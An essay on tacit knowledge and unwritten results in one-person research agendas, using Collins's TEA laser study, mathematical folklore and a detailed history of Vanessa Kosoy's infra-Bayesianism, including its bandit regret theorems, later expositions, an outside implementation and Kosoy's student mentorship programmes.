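# Tacit knowledge and unpublished results in one-person theoretical agendas

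## What a one-person research agenda leaves unwritten

A one-person research agenda is a research programme whose problems, definitions and priorities come mainly from one theorist, its architect, even if other people work on it. Such agendas exist in pure mathematics and in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. One example is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents as a basis for alignment. An architect usually knows much more than is in print, including conjectures in private notes, theorems mentioned in a talk, attempts that failed, and a sense of which problem to try next. Anyone who wants to check the work, join it, or continue it after the architect has left needs at least some of that knowledge.

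AI alignment has several of these agendas, partly because of how the field is funded. Theoretical work depends largely on philanthropic grants, and a small grant pays for one researcher or a handful, seldom for a department in which a dozen people know the same material. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field, had an entry called "Altair agent foundations", named after a single researcher, who corrected it in the comments.

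The theorists also had few agreed definitions, so they made their own. In infra-Bayesianism, a part of Kosoy's agenda, an agent's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions (or generalisations of such sets), and the agent judges each one by its worst case. John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, works with natural latents. A natural latent is a variable whose value can be recovered from any single part of a system, and once that value is known, the parts are independent of one another. Mastering one of these vocabularies does little to help someone read work in the other, and the person best able to teach either is its inventor.

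Journals have been scarce too. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the founders of a new journal complained that existing venues underserve foundational alignment research. Much of that research appears as posts on the Alignment Forum and its parent site, LessWrong. *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the same group, acknowledges that online posting is extremely fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but says that most work gets no deep expert review. Their Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, its senior editors, who include Kosoy, would like more negative results, including "formalization attempts that failed for an articulable reason".

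A theorist can publish an incomplete definition in a forum post and correct it later. Ideas appear sooner this way, but in pieces, and outsiders who try to map the field see only some of the pieces. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers papers and blog posts but not privately circulated documents, and its compilers admit that they mostly fail to capture early-stage work that is still hard to read.

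### Knowing without being able to tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularised the idea that science rests on tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and his first example was a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to explain how. He explained this by distinguishing two sorts of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular acts without attending to them. If she switches her attention to those acts one by one, the performance fails.

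Polanyi's intellectual examples are more relevant to mathematics than his bicycle example. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still fail to recognise it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice before she can classify new insects. Polanyi accepted that analysis can reveal some of the hidden elements, as motion studies do for athletes, so tacit knowledge can later become explicit. He also accepted that people teach skills successfully, but the pupil has to fill a gap in the instructions himself, and in doing so he discovers something the teacher could not tell him.

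Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks Polanyi treated different kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book on the subject, he separates three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle, and science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society or a community of practice, such as a master baker's sense of how much variation in a loaf is acceptable. Collins sees no foreseeable way to make the collective kind explicit. The three usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks the knowledge.

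Tacit knowledge, if the term includes the relational kind, is whatever a person knows and uses but has not put into words, whether or not it is hard to state. This broad definition is useful for studying theorists, because an outsider who finds a gap in an argument rarely knows at first whether the missing knowledge is hard to state or has just not been stated.

### The laser that nobody built from the papers

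The best-known evidence comes from Collins's first published paper, *The TEA Set* (1974), which he drafted before he had heard of Polanyi. It traced the spread of a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 (TEA) laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven, and later people at five laboratories in North America. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

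Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using sources that included preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had transferred staff to or from one. Go-betweens were no help unless they had built a laser themselves. Respondents described two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had not built one.

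The written descriptions of the laser omitted, among other things, the length of one wire. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long lead has too much inductance for the laser to work. People who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor up near the electrode, but those who had only the circuit diagram put it on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Written information could also overstate the precision needed. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which one recipient found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

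Some of the laser builders' silence was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to show that you have done the thing, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing. The builders also did not fully understand the laser themselves, and one had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Collins later classed much of what they knew as relational, which is moderately encouraging because people can write relational knowledge down. A later article did give scale drawings and even manufacturers' part numbers, but its readers at one American university still began by telephoning its authors.

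Collins meant the argument to cover theory as well. In his view, all knowledge, however pure, rests on rules that people follow without stating them, such as the rules for what counts as the same *x* in an equation. But his data are about hardware. He conceded that he did not know how to observe the same process among theorists, and that theorists report in surveys that they learn little through informal channels. His reply to the surveys was that people can be unaware of where their knowledge came from, which is plausible but hard to test.

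A complete proof also differs from a circuit diagram, because a competent reader can check it without visiting anybody. But a successor needs to do more than check proofs. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, treats understanding as a set of abilities, and cites Poincaré's remark that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another. Avigad starts from William Thurston, who measured success in mathematics by whether people come to think more clearly. If the laser study applies to mathematics at all, it probably applies more to continuing a programme than to verifying a finished theorem.

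### Five kinds of unwritten mathematics

What an architect leaves unwritten falls roughly into five kinds, and one small theorem that Avigad discusses can illustrate them all. The theorem is that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. Diophantus noted, for example, that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4².

Suppose a theorist has seen this happen in fifty cases and relies on it, but her notebook records only the cases and not the general statement. A reader who finds the line about 65 cannot tell whether she believes something about all such products, only about products of primes, or nothing general at all. Writing the statement down would take one sentence, but it is harder for her to notice that it needs writing, because it is obvious to her.

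She may instead state the theorem and omit the proof. A theorem that somebody claims in a talk, comment, letter or short post without a full public proof is an announced result. In this case the missing proof is one line of school algebra:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

A write-up is a text that gives definitions, statements and proofs in enough detail for an outsider to check them. For a research result, it may run to sixty pages and take a year, and the attempt may reveal that the theorem is false. But a theorist who has the proof can, in principle, produce the write-up.

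Dead ends are even easier to lose. The obvious next step is to try three squares in place of two. This fails because 3 (1² + 1² + 1²) and 5 (2² + 1² + 0²) are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. A theorist who knows this and tells nobody leaves newcomers to try it again. This dead end takes one line to record, but most are messier. Four months without results do not prove that an approach is hopeless, and explaining honestly why one gave up can take longer than writing down a counterexample.

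The theorist may also change a definition without announcing it. Suppose that in her early notes "a sum of two squares" meant two squares of positive numbers, and that she later began to allow zero. The theorem that the product of two such sums is also a sum of two squares is true under the new definition but false under the old one, because 2 = 1² + 1², while 2 × 2 = 4 is only 2² + 0². An outsider who combines the old definition with the new theorem will find a "counterexample" and may spend a week on it before learning that the definition changed. A dated list of changes would take little work and prevent this, provided that the theorist remembers making them. The confusion is especially likely when an agenda appears as a series of forum posts, since the old posts stay online.

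The last kind of unwritten knowledge is judgement about which direction is promising. The theorem has another proof, which uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares, as the theorem states. Both proofs are correct. Avigad observes that the algebraic proof leaves the result mysterious, while the proof by norms draws on the study of larger number systems and their symmetries, which is now fundamental to number theory.

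A theorist's early advice to "try larger number systems" would have been sound but too vague to follow. If one uses √−5 in place of i, numbers no longer factor in only one way, since 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Somebody then has to decide whether to stop or look for a better theory, and that decision is easier to justify afterwards than at the time. Richard Dedekind found a better theory, in which he recovered unique factorisation by working with sets of numbers that he called ideals.

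This kind of judgement resembles the bedside diagnosis Polanyi described, and it may be hard to put in writing, unlike the other four kinds. Part of it may also be collective in Collins's sense, since what counts as a promising problem depends on what a community of mathematicians values. Some of it can still be conveyed by example. A think-aloud record, in which someone says what they are thinking while they solve a problem, at least preserves their choices in order, including the bad ones. It is an open question whether a listener can learn the judgement from those choices.

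### Folklore

Established fields also have folklore, results that specialists know and rely on but that nobody has properly published. The abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute's *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics* treats folklore as a normal part of mathematical research. Specialists use a folklore theorem much as they use any other. They call it well known, set it as an exercise, or build the next theorem on it. This works as long as enough people can reconstruct the argument on request, but it serves outsiders badly because they have no text to cite and may not know whom to ask.

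*On mathematical folklore* (2019) repeats the category theorist Paul Taylor's joke that folklore is a method of publication. Someone sketches a result on the back of an envelope and shows it to three people at a seminar in Chicago in 1973, and the only surviving evidence is a remark overheard at Columbia in 1976. If a younger person then dares to write out a proper proof and submit it for publication, it is harshly rejected.

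Mistakes in an architect's private results are harder to catch than mistakes in folklore. Many people know the folklore, so someone who remembers the correct version may notice a mistaken one. The unwritten part of a one-person agenda may be known only to the architect, which leaves nobody else to ask and nobody in a position to object. Formalisation, which means writing a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, makes no allowance for either kind of result, because "well known" is not a step that a computer can check.

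### Reasons for not publishing

The plainest reason work goes unwritten is that explaining an old result takes time away from finding a new one, and the demand for explanation can be heavy. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances halted his development programme for a full year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles.

Perfectionism can also keep work unpublished. Avigad notes that mathematicians often rework a finished proof substantially, separating out lemmas and simplifying the argument. Dedekind published four versions of his proof of unique factorisation for ideals. A theorist with the same standards but less willingness to show intermediate drafts would have left three of them unpublished.

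A theorist may also leave a result unpublished because she doubts it. Perhaps a lemma holds in every case she has tried, but she has no general proof and would rather wait than risk a retraction. Outsiders can't tell whether she is silent because of doubt or lack of time, which is one reason announced but unpublished results are hard to evaluate.

Researchers are more often cautious about misuse in AI alignment than in most of mathematics. A better theory of how agents learn could help people build more capable agents as well as safer ones, and a researcher who worries about this may share a result with only a few colleagues.

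Finally, the rewards for filling these gaps are weak. nLab's *folklore*, a page of a wiki that category theorists maintain, includes a complaint that leading figures in homotopy theory often announce results with only an outline of a proof. Those who later supply the details are credited with completing the write-up of someone else's theorem, not with solving a problem. Distillation, a new explanation of existing work that is easier to learn from, faces a similar difficulty because its writer is usually not the original author and it need not contain a new theorem. However, the Alignment Journal's editors promise in *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* to accept insightful synthesis without strict novelty, if the work is also correct and valuable to other researchers.

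## Infra-Bayesianism, from scattered posts to published theorems

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report on her programme (the LTA), Kosoy (2023) hopes that a mathematical theory of agents will do for AI alignment what proofs do for cryptography. A researcher with a good enough model of an AI design could prove that the design is aligned, or at least state a well-supported conjecture that it is. The researcher would then only need to check that the model's assumptions hold for the real system. Kosoy grants that this check takes care, since a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

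She starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and even as an ideal it is weak because its guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly right.

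Learning theorists call a problem realizable if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, and nonrealizable otherwise. Any real agent faces nonrealizable problems, because the world contains the agent itself and other things at least as complicated. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", since it must be able to work with all of its hypotheses. A Bayesian agent in this position still updates its beliefs, but it may grow confident in a false hypothesis.

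Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses to be incomplete. An agent that cannot model a whole stream of data may still learn that every other bit is zero. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions in which every other bit is zero.

### A choice between two arms

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms", as on a row of slot machines, and sees the reward. Suppose arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability exactly 0.5. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.9], which may change each round, and the agent has no idea what determines it.

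A Bayesian has to put a distribution on A's probability. If she uses a uniform distribution, A is worth 0.65 on average, so she picks A. An infra-Bayesian values each arm by its worst case, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so she picks B.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, motivates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox, in which people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They usually pay less for a bet on an urn of unknown composition than on one with 50 red and 50 black balls, whichever colour they bet on. No Bayesian prior explains this, because if a correct bet pays $100, a Bayesian's values for "red" and "black" must add up to $100 for each urn. But someone who allows the chance of red to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and assumes the worst will value each bet on the unknown urn at $40 and each bet on the known urn at $50.

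Regret measures how far an agent falls short of what it could have had. In Kosoy's version the standard of comparison is the best guaranteed reward:

Regret over N rounds = N × (best worst-case reward per round) − (worst-case expected total the agent actually gets)

In the example, the first term is 0.5N. An agent that always plays B has zero regret, and one that always plays A has regret 0.5N − 0.4N = 0.1N. If A pays with probability 0.9 every time, the agent that always plays B earns 0.4 less per round on average than it would by playing A, yet still has zero regret. Kosoy acknowledges that this standard is weaker than the usual one and describes that as the tradeoff for assuming less about the environment.

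So far the agent has had nothing to learn. Suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, that A pays with a probability in [0.6, 0.9] and B again with 0.5. If that is true, A is the better arm, with a guaranteed 0.6. The agent can start with A and switch to B only if A's average payoff falls clearly below 0.6, which rules out the second hypothesis. Even if the first hypothesis was true all along, the agent has lost little, because A's average payoff stayed near 0.6 until the switch. Learning theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than N whichever hypothesis is true, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

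### A write-up that turned into a theory

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of an attempt to write up Vanessa Kosoy's earlier ideas about incomplete models. She had published them in scattered posts, and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, thought they deserved one short, centralised post. Diffractor and Kosoy (2020) report in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the mathematics "didn't really work" once they got into the details. Kosoy then found a more general theory that included her earlier ideas as special cases. The short post became five months of work and a series of long posts, the first published on 26 August 2020. Kosoy originated almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and typed everything up.

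One obstacle was updating. A Bayesian revises one distribution after each observation, so the obvious extension is to revise every member of the set separately. The introduction uses a coin game to show why this fails. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments, and has no probabilities for them. In the first, COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly right, which leaves two plans to compare:

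| Plan | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, it learns nothing about which environment it is in, since both made heads equally likely. Either answer could now earn 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to the plan.

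The remedy is to remember what the agent would have earned on the branch that did not happen. In COPY the tails branch contributed 0.5 to the average, and in REVERSE HEADS it contributed 0.25. With these amounts added back, "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5, as before the toss. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore consists of pairs, each with a measure for what may still happen and a number for the reward from branches already ruled out. The status report describes this update rule as equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already given in different mathematical language.

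Kosoy's posts on incomplete models must have looked finished except for their presentation. Problems appeared when she and Appel tried to write out the details, and it seems unlikely that either could have predicted them from the posts. Kosoy's intuition was right in that a similar theory worked, but a faithful transcription of her posts would have preserved one that failed. If Appel had been unable to consult her, the project might well have ended with a list of errors.

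The theory kept changing after publication. A later review under the post, evidently by Appel, gives the example of the "Nirvana trick", which handles environments that react to the agent's plan and not only to its actions. Each environment contains a fixed guess at the plan, and the agent receives an enormous reward if it ever acts against the guess. Because the agent judges a plan by its worst case, environments with wrong guesses drop out. According to the review, the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly once the mathematics is as elegant as possible. By then Appel could explain many of the later posts better from scratch and was writing a "living textbook" to do so. The best version of the theory was therefore mostly unpublished again for a while.

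### Readers who bounced off

Nineteen months after the first post, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism to others. LessWrong's index page *Infra-Bayesianism* dates the advertisement to 23 March 2022. Demski, an alignment theorist, thought the framework very promising because it gives guarantees about decisions, whereas rival approaches mostly give guarantees about predictions. But several people had told him they "bounced off" the existing texts, and he was tempted to call the experience near-universal. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas confidently in his own research.

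The job required full command of the mathematics (mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis) and good judgement about exposition. Possible tasks included independent explanations from the ground up and help with a textbook and exercises. A day later, Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement with a forum of category theorists, remarking that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could use.

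Several readers who replied to Demski described where they got stuck. One had looked for textbooks and conference talks on "inframeasure theory", found no videos, and only then realised that the sequence was original research. The same reader still could not say in words what an inframeasure was, and guessed that it might be a way to "put some bayes in your bayes". A mathematician who had once been keen on alignment theory wrote that it was hard to tell whether infra-Bayesianism was worth learning without already knowing what it was about. Another reader said the AXRP interview was the first thing on the subject that had made sense.

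Even the helpful answers had gaps. One explained the theory well and plainly as a generalisation of sets of probability distributions with a proper update rule, but the writer noted in brackets that they were forgetting why one can't simply update every distribution in the set. Someone who wrote of "our main novelty" replied in two sentences that plans made in advance would then differ from decisions made after updating, as in the coin game. The 2020 introduction had already given this reason, but a capable reader who had studied the material had not retained it.

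Collins would probably call most of this relational knowledge, and the suggestions in the thread mostly assumed that somebody could write it down. Readers asked for an FAQ, a wiki, a recorded talk, a text made only of examples, and a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that sacrificed generality to convey the main idea. One proposed paying $50,000 to $100,000 for tasks of a few hundred hours. The time estimate was plausible, since *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a video series for beginners from the same year, required its makers to spend about 400 hours between them just learning the theory. Somebody later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who then produced something, and the full reply was "Yes".

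### One theorem, from a footnote to a thesis

The reply containing the phrase "our main novelty" ended with an announced result. Its author wrote that they "only began to work on" learning algorithms, and a footnote added that since some initial observations they had found regret bounds for "stochastic linear affine bandits". The regret grew like √n in general and like log n in the "gap case", given "an appropriate definition" of gap, and the algorithm was a standard type called UCB. The reply gave no further statement or proof. Kosoy later published exactly these two bounds, so the footnote is almost certainly hers.

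The two rates differ greatly. Over a million rounds, √n is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of n is about 14. But a reader in 2022 could not have checked either claim, or even stated the second one precisely, because the definition of the gap was missing.

Thirteen months after the advertisement, the status report listed the result as an upcoming paper. The proof appeared on 10 May 2024 in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The footnote cannot be older than the advertisement above it, so the proof appeared at most 25 and a half months after the footnote. The thesis is more than 160 pages long, and well over half of it is appendices, mostly proofs.

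The published bounds have the announced rates. If one leaves out logarithmic factors in the first bound, smaller factors in the second, and a term in each that does not grow with N, they are:

General case: R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S

Gap case: R² · D_Z⁴ · D_W^(5/3) · ln N / (S² · g)

Here D_Z is the dimension of the space containing the hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes on the outcome. R measures the size of the largest hypothesis. S is an angle-like quantity that becomes small when the outcomes a hypothesis allows barely touch the edge of what is possible. None of these appeared in the footnote, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the theorem, because a √N bound multiplied by an enormous factor is of little use for a realistic number of rounds. Kosoy also proves that R, S and D_Z have to appear in some form in any bound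 of this type, but she doesn't know whether D_W does. For ordinary linear bandits, a special case, her bound is worse than the best known one by a factor of the dimension.

The letter g is the gap. In an ordinary bandit, the gap is the difference in average reward between the best arm and the next best. That definition does not carry over, because an arm no longer has a single average reward. Kosoy instead considers pairs of hypotheses, one true and one false, where the false one implies at least as high a reward as the true one but ranks the wrong arm best. The agent will be drawn to that arm, and the gap affects how quickly it will notice the mistake. The gap is the smallest distance, over all such pairs, between the average outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm. A sufficient condition is that the worst case of the best arm exceeds the *best* case of every inferior arm by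 at least g. Arms A and B fail it, because A might give a reward of 0.9 and B gives only 0.5.

The algorithm, imprecise UCB, is optimistic. From the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. When the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set of hypotheses substantially, it discards those that fit badly and repeats the process with the rest. Either the optimism is justified and the agent loses nothing, or the agent learns something, which can happen only a limited number of times.

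Few readers would have noticed the restriction implied by the word "affine" in the footnote. The theorem covers hypotheses that consist of equalities and leave everything else open. In one of Kosoy's examples, residents of a town make a fixed average number of leisure trips but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. "Arm A pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9" is an inequality. If the agent sees only the payoff, a hypothesis covered by the theorem can fix A's probability exactly or leave it unconstrained, but can't limit it to a narrower range. Such a range is the most natural first example of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, so the theory's first substantial learning theorem doesn't cover that example, at least without a more elaborate description of the outcomes.

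The reason for the restriction is a family of problems, constructed by Kosoy, in which each hypothesis requires only that the average outcome lie, in the limit, on one side of a plane in D-dimensional space. Regret must then grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 5 this is the familiar √N, but with D = 21 it is N^0.9, which is hardly learning at all. According to the thesis, simple bandits with inequalities often do badly for similar reasons. A footnote records that this obstacle stopped Kosoy's early attempts to find regret bounds, but does not give the argument. Anyone who tries to generalise the two-arm example may run into the same obstacle, and will have to reconstruct the reason from a theorem about a different case.

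The thesis also leaves out the proof of a technical fact, though it credits Felix Harder with suggesting the proof. In the post that announced the thesis, *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), Kosoy names an open question that she omitted because it would have needed too much context to motivate. A later comment there says that the problem still has no computationally efficient algorithm, probably because "nobody got around to solving it" and not because it is very difficult. A newcomer looking for a first project would find that judgement more useful than most of the theorems, but the thesis says only that the question seems important.

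Kosoy's claim held up, and the two years of work produced a definition, lower bounds and an account of the method's limits. Until then, outsiders had only two growth rates and had to decide whether to take Kosoy's word for the rest. An abridged version by Kosoy has since appeared in volume 26 of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### Later explanations and a more general theorem

Kosoy wrote her April 2023 status report partly in response to the kind of confusion Demski had described. She explained that most of the LTA's written output was technical and left people unsure what the mathematics was for. She kept having to explain the motivation in private conversations and thought it more efficient to have a text to point to. People also confused the LTA with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it.

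Kosoy also wanted the report to help other people work on the agenda. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme does not help much. Kosoy disagreed in the case of the LTA, which she thought had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel, and the report lists them by number. ALTER, an Israeli research organisation, had also just announced a prize for work on the agenda, and she hoped that competitors would use the report.

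The list is now partly out of date. One item asked for an infra-Bayesian version of the "eluder dimension", a measure of how hard a class of hypotheses is to learn. Kosoy later added a note saying that they had done "even better", referring to work she and Appel posted in April 2025. Appel, who wrote the 2020 write-up, was the first author. They extended the most general existing theory of regret bounds, due to Dylan Foster and colleagues, to worst-case hypotheses. The extended theory covers linear bandits and reinforcement learning with a small number of states, where actions have consequences beyond the current round. It improves on the earlier bounds in both settings, but it does not address efficient computation, and its bounds are not quite as tight as those of the theory it extends. A newcomer comparable to Appel in 2020 would have better texts to start from today.

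The theory's inventors consider Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began to appear in May 2025, the best of those texts. Its posts first explain why Bayesianism is inadequate for alignment, then introduce reinforcement learning, and only in August cover sets of distributions and what it means to learn them. The 2020 sequence, by contrast, introduced measures with added reward terms in its first post. That post now begins with a notice that Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy no longer recommend the sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and it was not optimised for teaching. According to the notice, the sequence does contain some results not covered anywhere else.

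A student who learns the current notation from Gelb therefore has to learn an older one to read those results, and has to work out which definitions have changed and which have only been renamed. The notice gives her some warning, which most old forum posts don't, but it doesn't list the results that exist only in the old notation. Someone who knows both versions could compile a useful list quickly.

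### An implementation by outsiders

In 2026 a team of fifteen people, including neither Kosoy nor Appel, turned the theory into working code. Most of them were at universities, and they worked together through SPAR, a research mentorship programme. A workshop at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). For the theory they cite the 2020 sequence, the 2023 status report and two of Gelb's posts, but not the thesis or its successors. The team may have worked from written sources alone, which none of Collins's laser builders managed to do, though some members may also have had help in conversation.

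Their agent stores each belief as a finite list of the pairs from the coin game, each consisting of a weighted probability measure and a number for reward on branches already ruled out. It values a policy by the lowest score that any pair gives it. When the agent has grounds for probabilities, it combines beliefs by taking a weighted average, as a Bayesian would. Otherwise, it puts them all in the list, and the worst one determines the policy's value. To keep the computation manageable, the list contains only the extreme points of the set, like the corners of a polygon. An update never creates new extreme points, so the list does not grow.

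With a single pair in the list, the theory reduces to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and in four test bandits the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian. In the next test, which resembled the example of arms A and B, one arm gave a reward with a probability in [0.3, 0.7] and the other with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. The agent chose the second, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. It beat Bayesian agents whose priors were concentrated on a single corner of the possible range. Aryal and colleagues concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the result shows only that the code follows the rule. A test with one arm in [0.4, 0.9] and the other at exactly 0.5 would have distinguished the two approaches, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the first arm and the infra-Bayesian agent would choose the second.

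They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, open box alone. With $10 possible in the closed box and $1 in the open one, taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent correctly switched at that threshold, but it had been told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

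The most informative experiment was a bandit with a dangerous arm. One arm paid with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. In "risky" worlds the better-paying arm also carried a chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as possibilities without probabilities, and the Bayesian agents had a definite expectation of how common risky worlds were. These are the results for Bayesians that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

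| Risky worlds in reality | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one that was right. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian's. These results support the paper's title only if its last three words are included. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much one trusts one's prior, and the experiment can't determine either.

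Aryal and colleagues also measure regret differently from Kosoy's theorems. They compare the agent with the best policy for someone who knows the true world, which is a harder standard than the best guaranteed reward, so their results neither confirm nor contradict her bounds. The agent could lose 1,000 on the dangerous arm and carry on choosing, so the arm is not what learning theorists call a trap, which is an action with irrevocable consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do where there may be traps. The code handles only small sets of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and decisions without lasting effects, and the team was still working on problems with more than one step.

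## Students who write up Vanessa Kosoy's ideas

Since 2022 Kosoy has also recruited students to write up ideas she has only sketched. She mentored the first of them in the winter of 2022 through MATS (formerly SERI MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment with established researchers for a few months. A year later she offered to mentor there again. In February 2025 she announced a programme of her own, which never ran, and in January 2026 she invited people to work with her through PIBBSS, a summer fellowship.

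Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, gives the fullest description of the arrangement. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. She did not ask for formal credentials, but applicants needed to have proved non-trivial theorems of their own, and a strong candidate would have at least one publication or preprint. Applicants would receive a test with several mathematical problems in April, and she would accept two to four people in May. From the end of May to the end of August, each participant would receive a stipend and work on a project from her list, alone or in a group. Participants would speak to her by video every week and meet in person for a two-week workshop.

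Students were usually meant to produce a post on the Alignment Forum that explained one of Kosoy's existing ideas in more detail, or more rigorously, than any previous text. The post might also prove some basic results that later work would need.

The MATS version was similar, with a one-hour group call each week, replies to written questions within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, the page that advertised Kosoy's track, ideal candidates had experience making vague descriptions of mathematical ideas rigorous. Polanyi thought every pupil has to fill a gap in the teacher's instructions, and Kosoy's track sought applicants who could already do this.

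### What applicants could not find out

The 2025 announcement did not at first list the projects. A reader, Vinayak Pathak, asked to see the list before deciding whether to apply, since applying would take a fair amount of time. Kosoy added nine examples, warning that they were neither exhaustive nor precise. They included "ambidistributions", "string machines" and the "infinitary bridge transform", names that tell a newcomer very little. For more detail, the announcement linked to the brief notes Kosoy had been posting on LessWrong in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, so applicants had to judge the projects from the same sketchy material that the projects were supposed to replace.

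Kosoy reported in the comments that interest had been modest, and asked what had held people back. One reader had put off deciding until after an online course on learning theory, which they assumed was vaguely related. Another asked whether the field had dangerous topics to avoid, and got no public answer. One person had found only tedious proofs for two of the selection problems for the 2023 MATS track, and no method for a third. After applications closed, they asked what the intended approaches were, but nobody replied in public.

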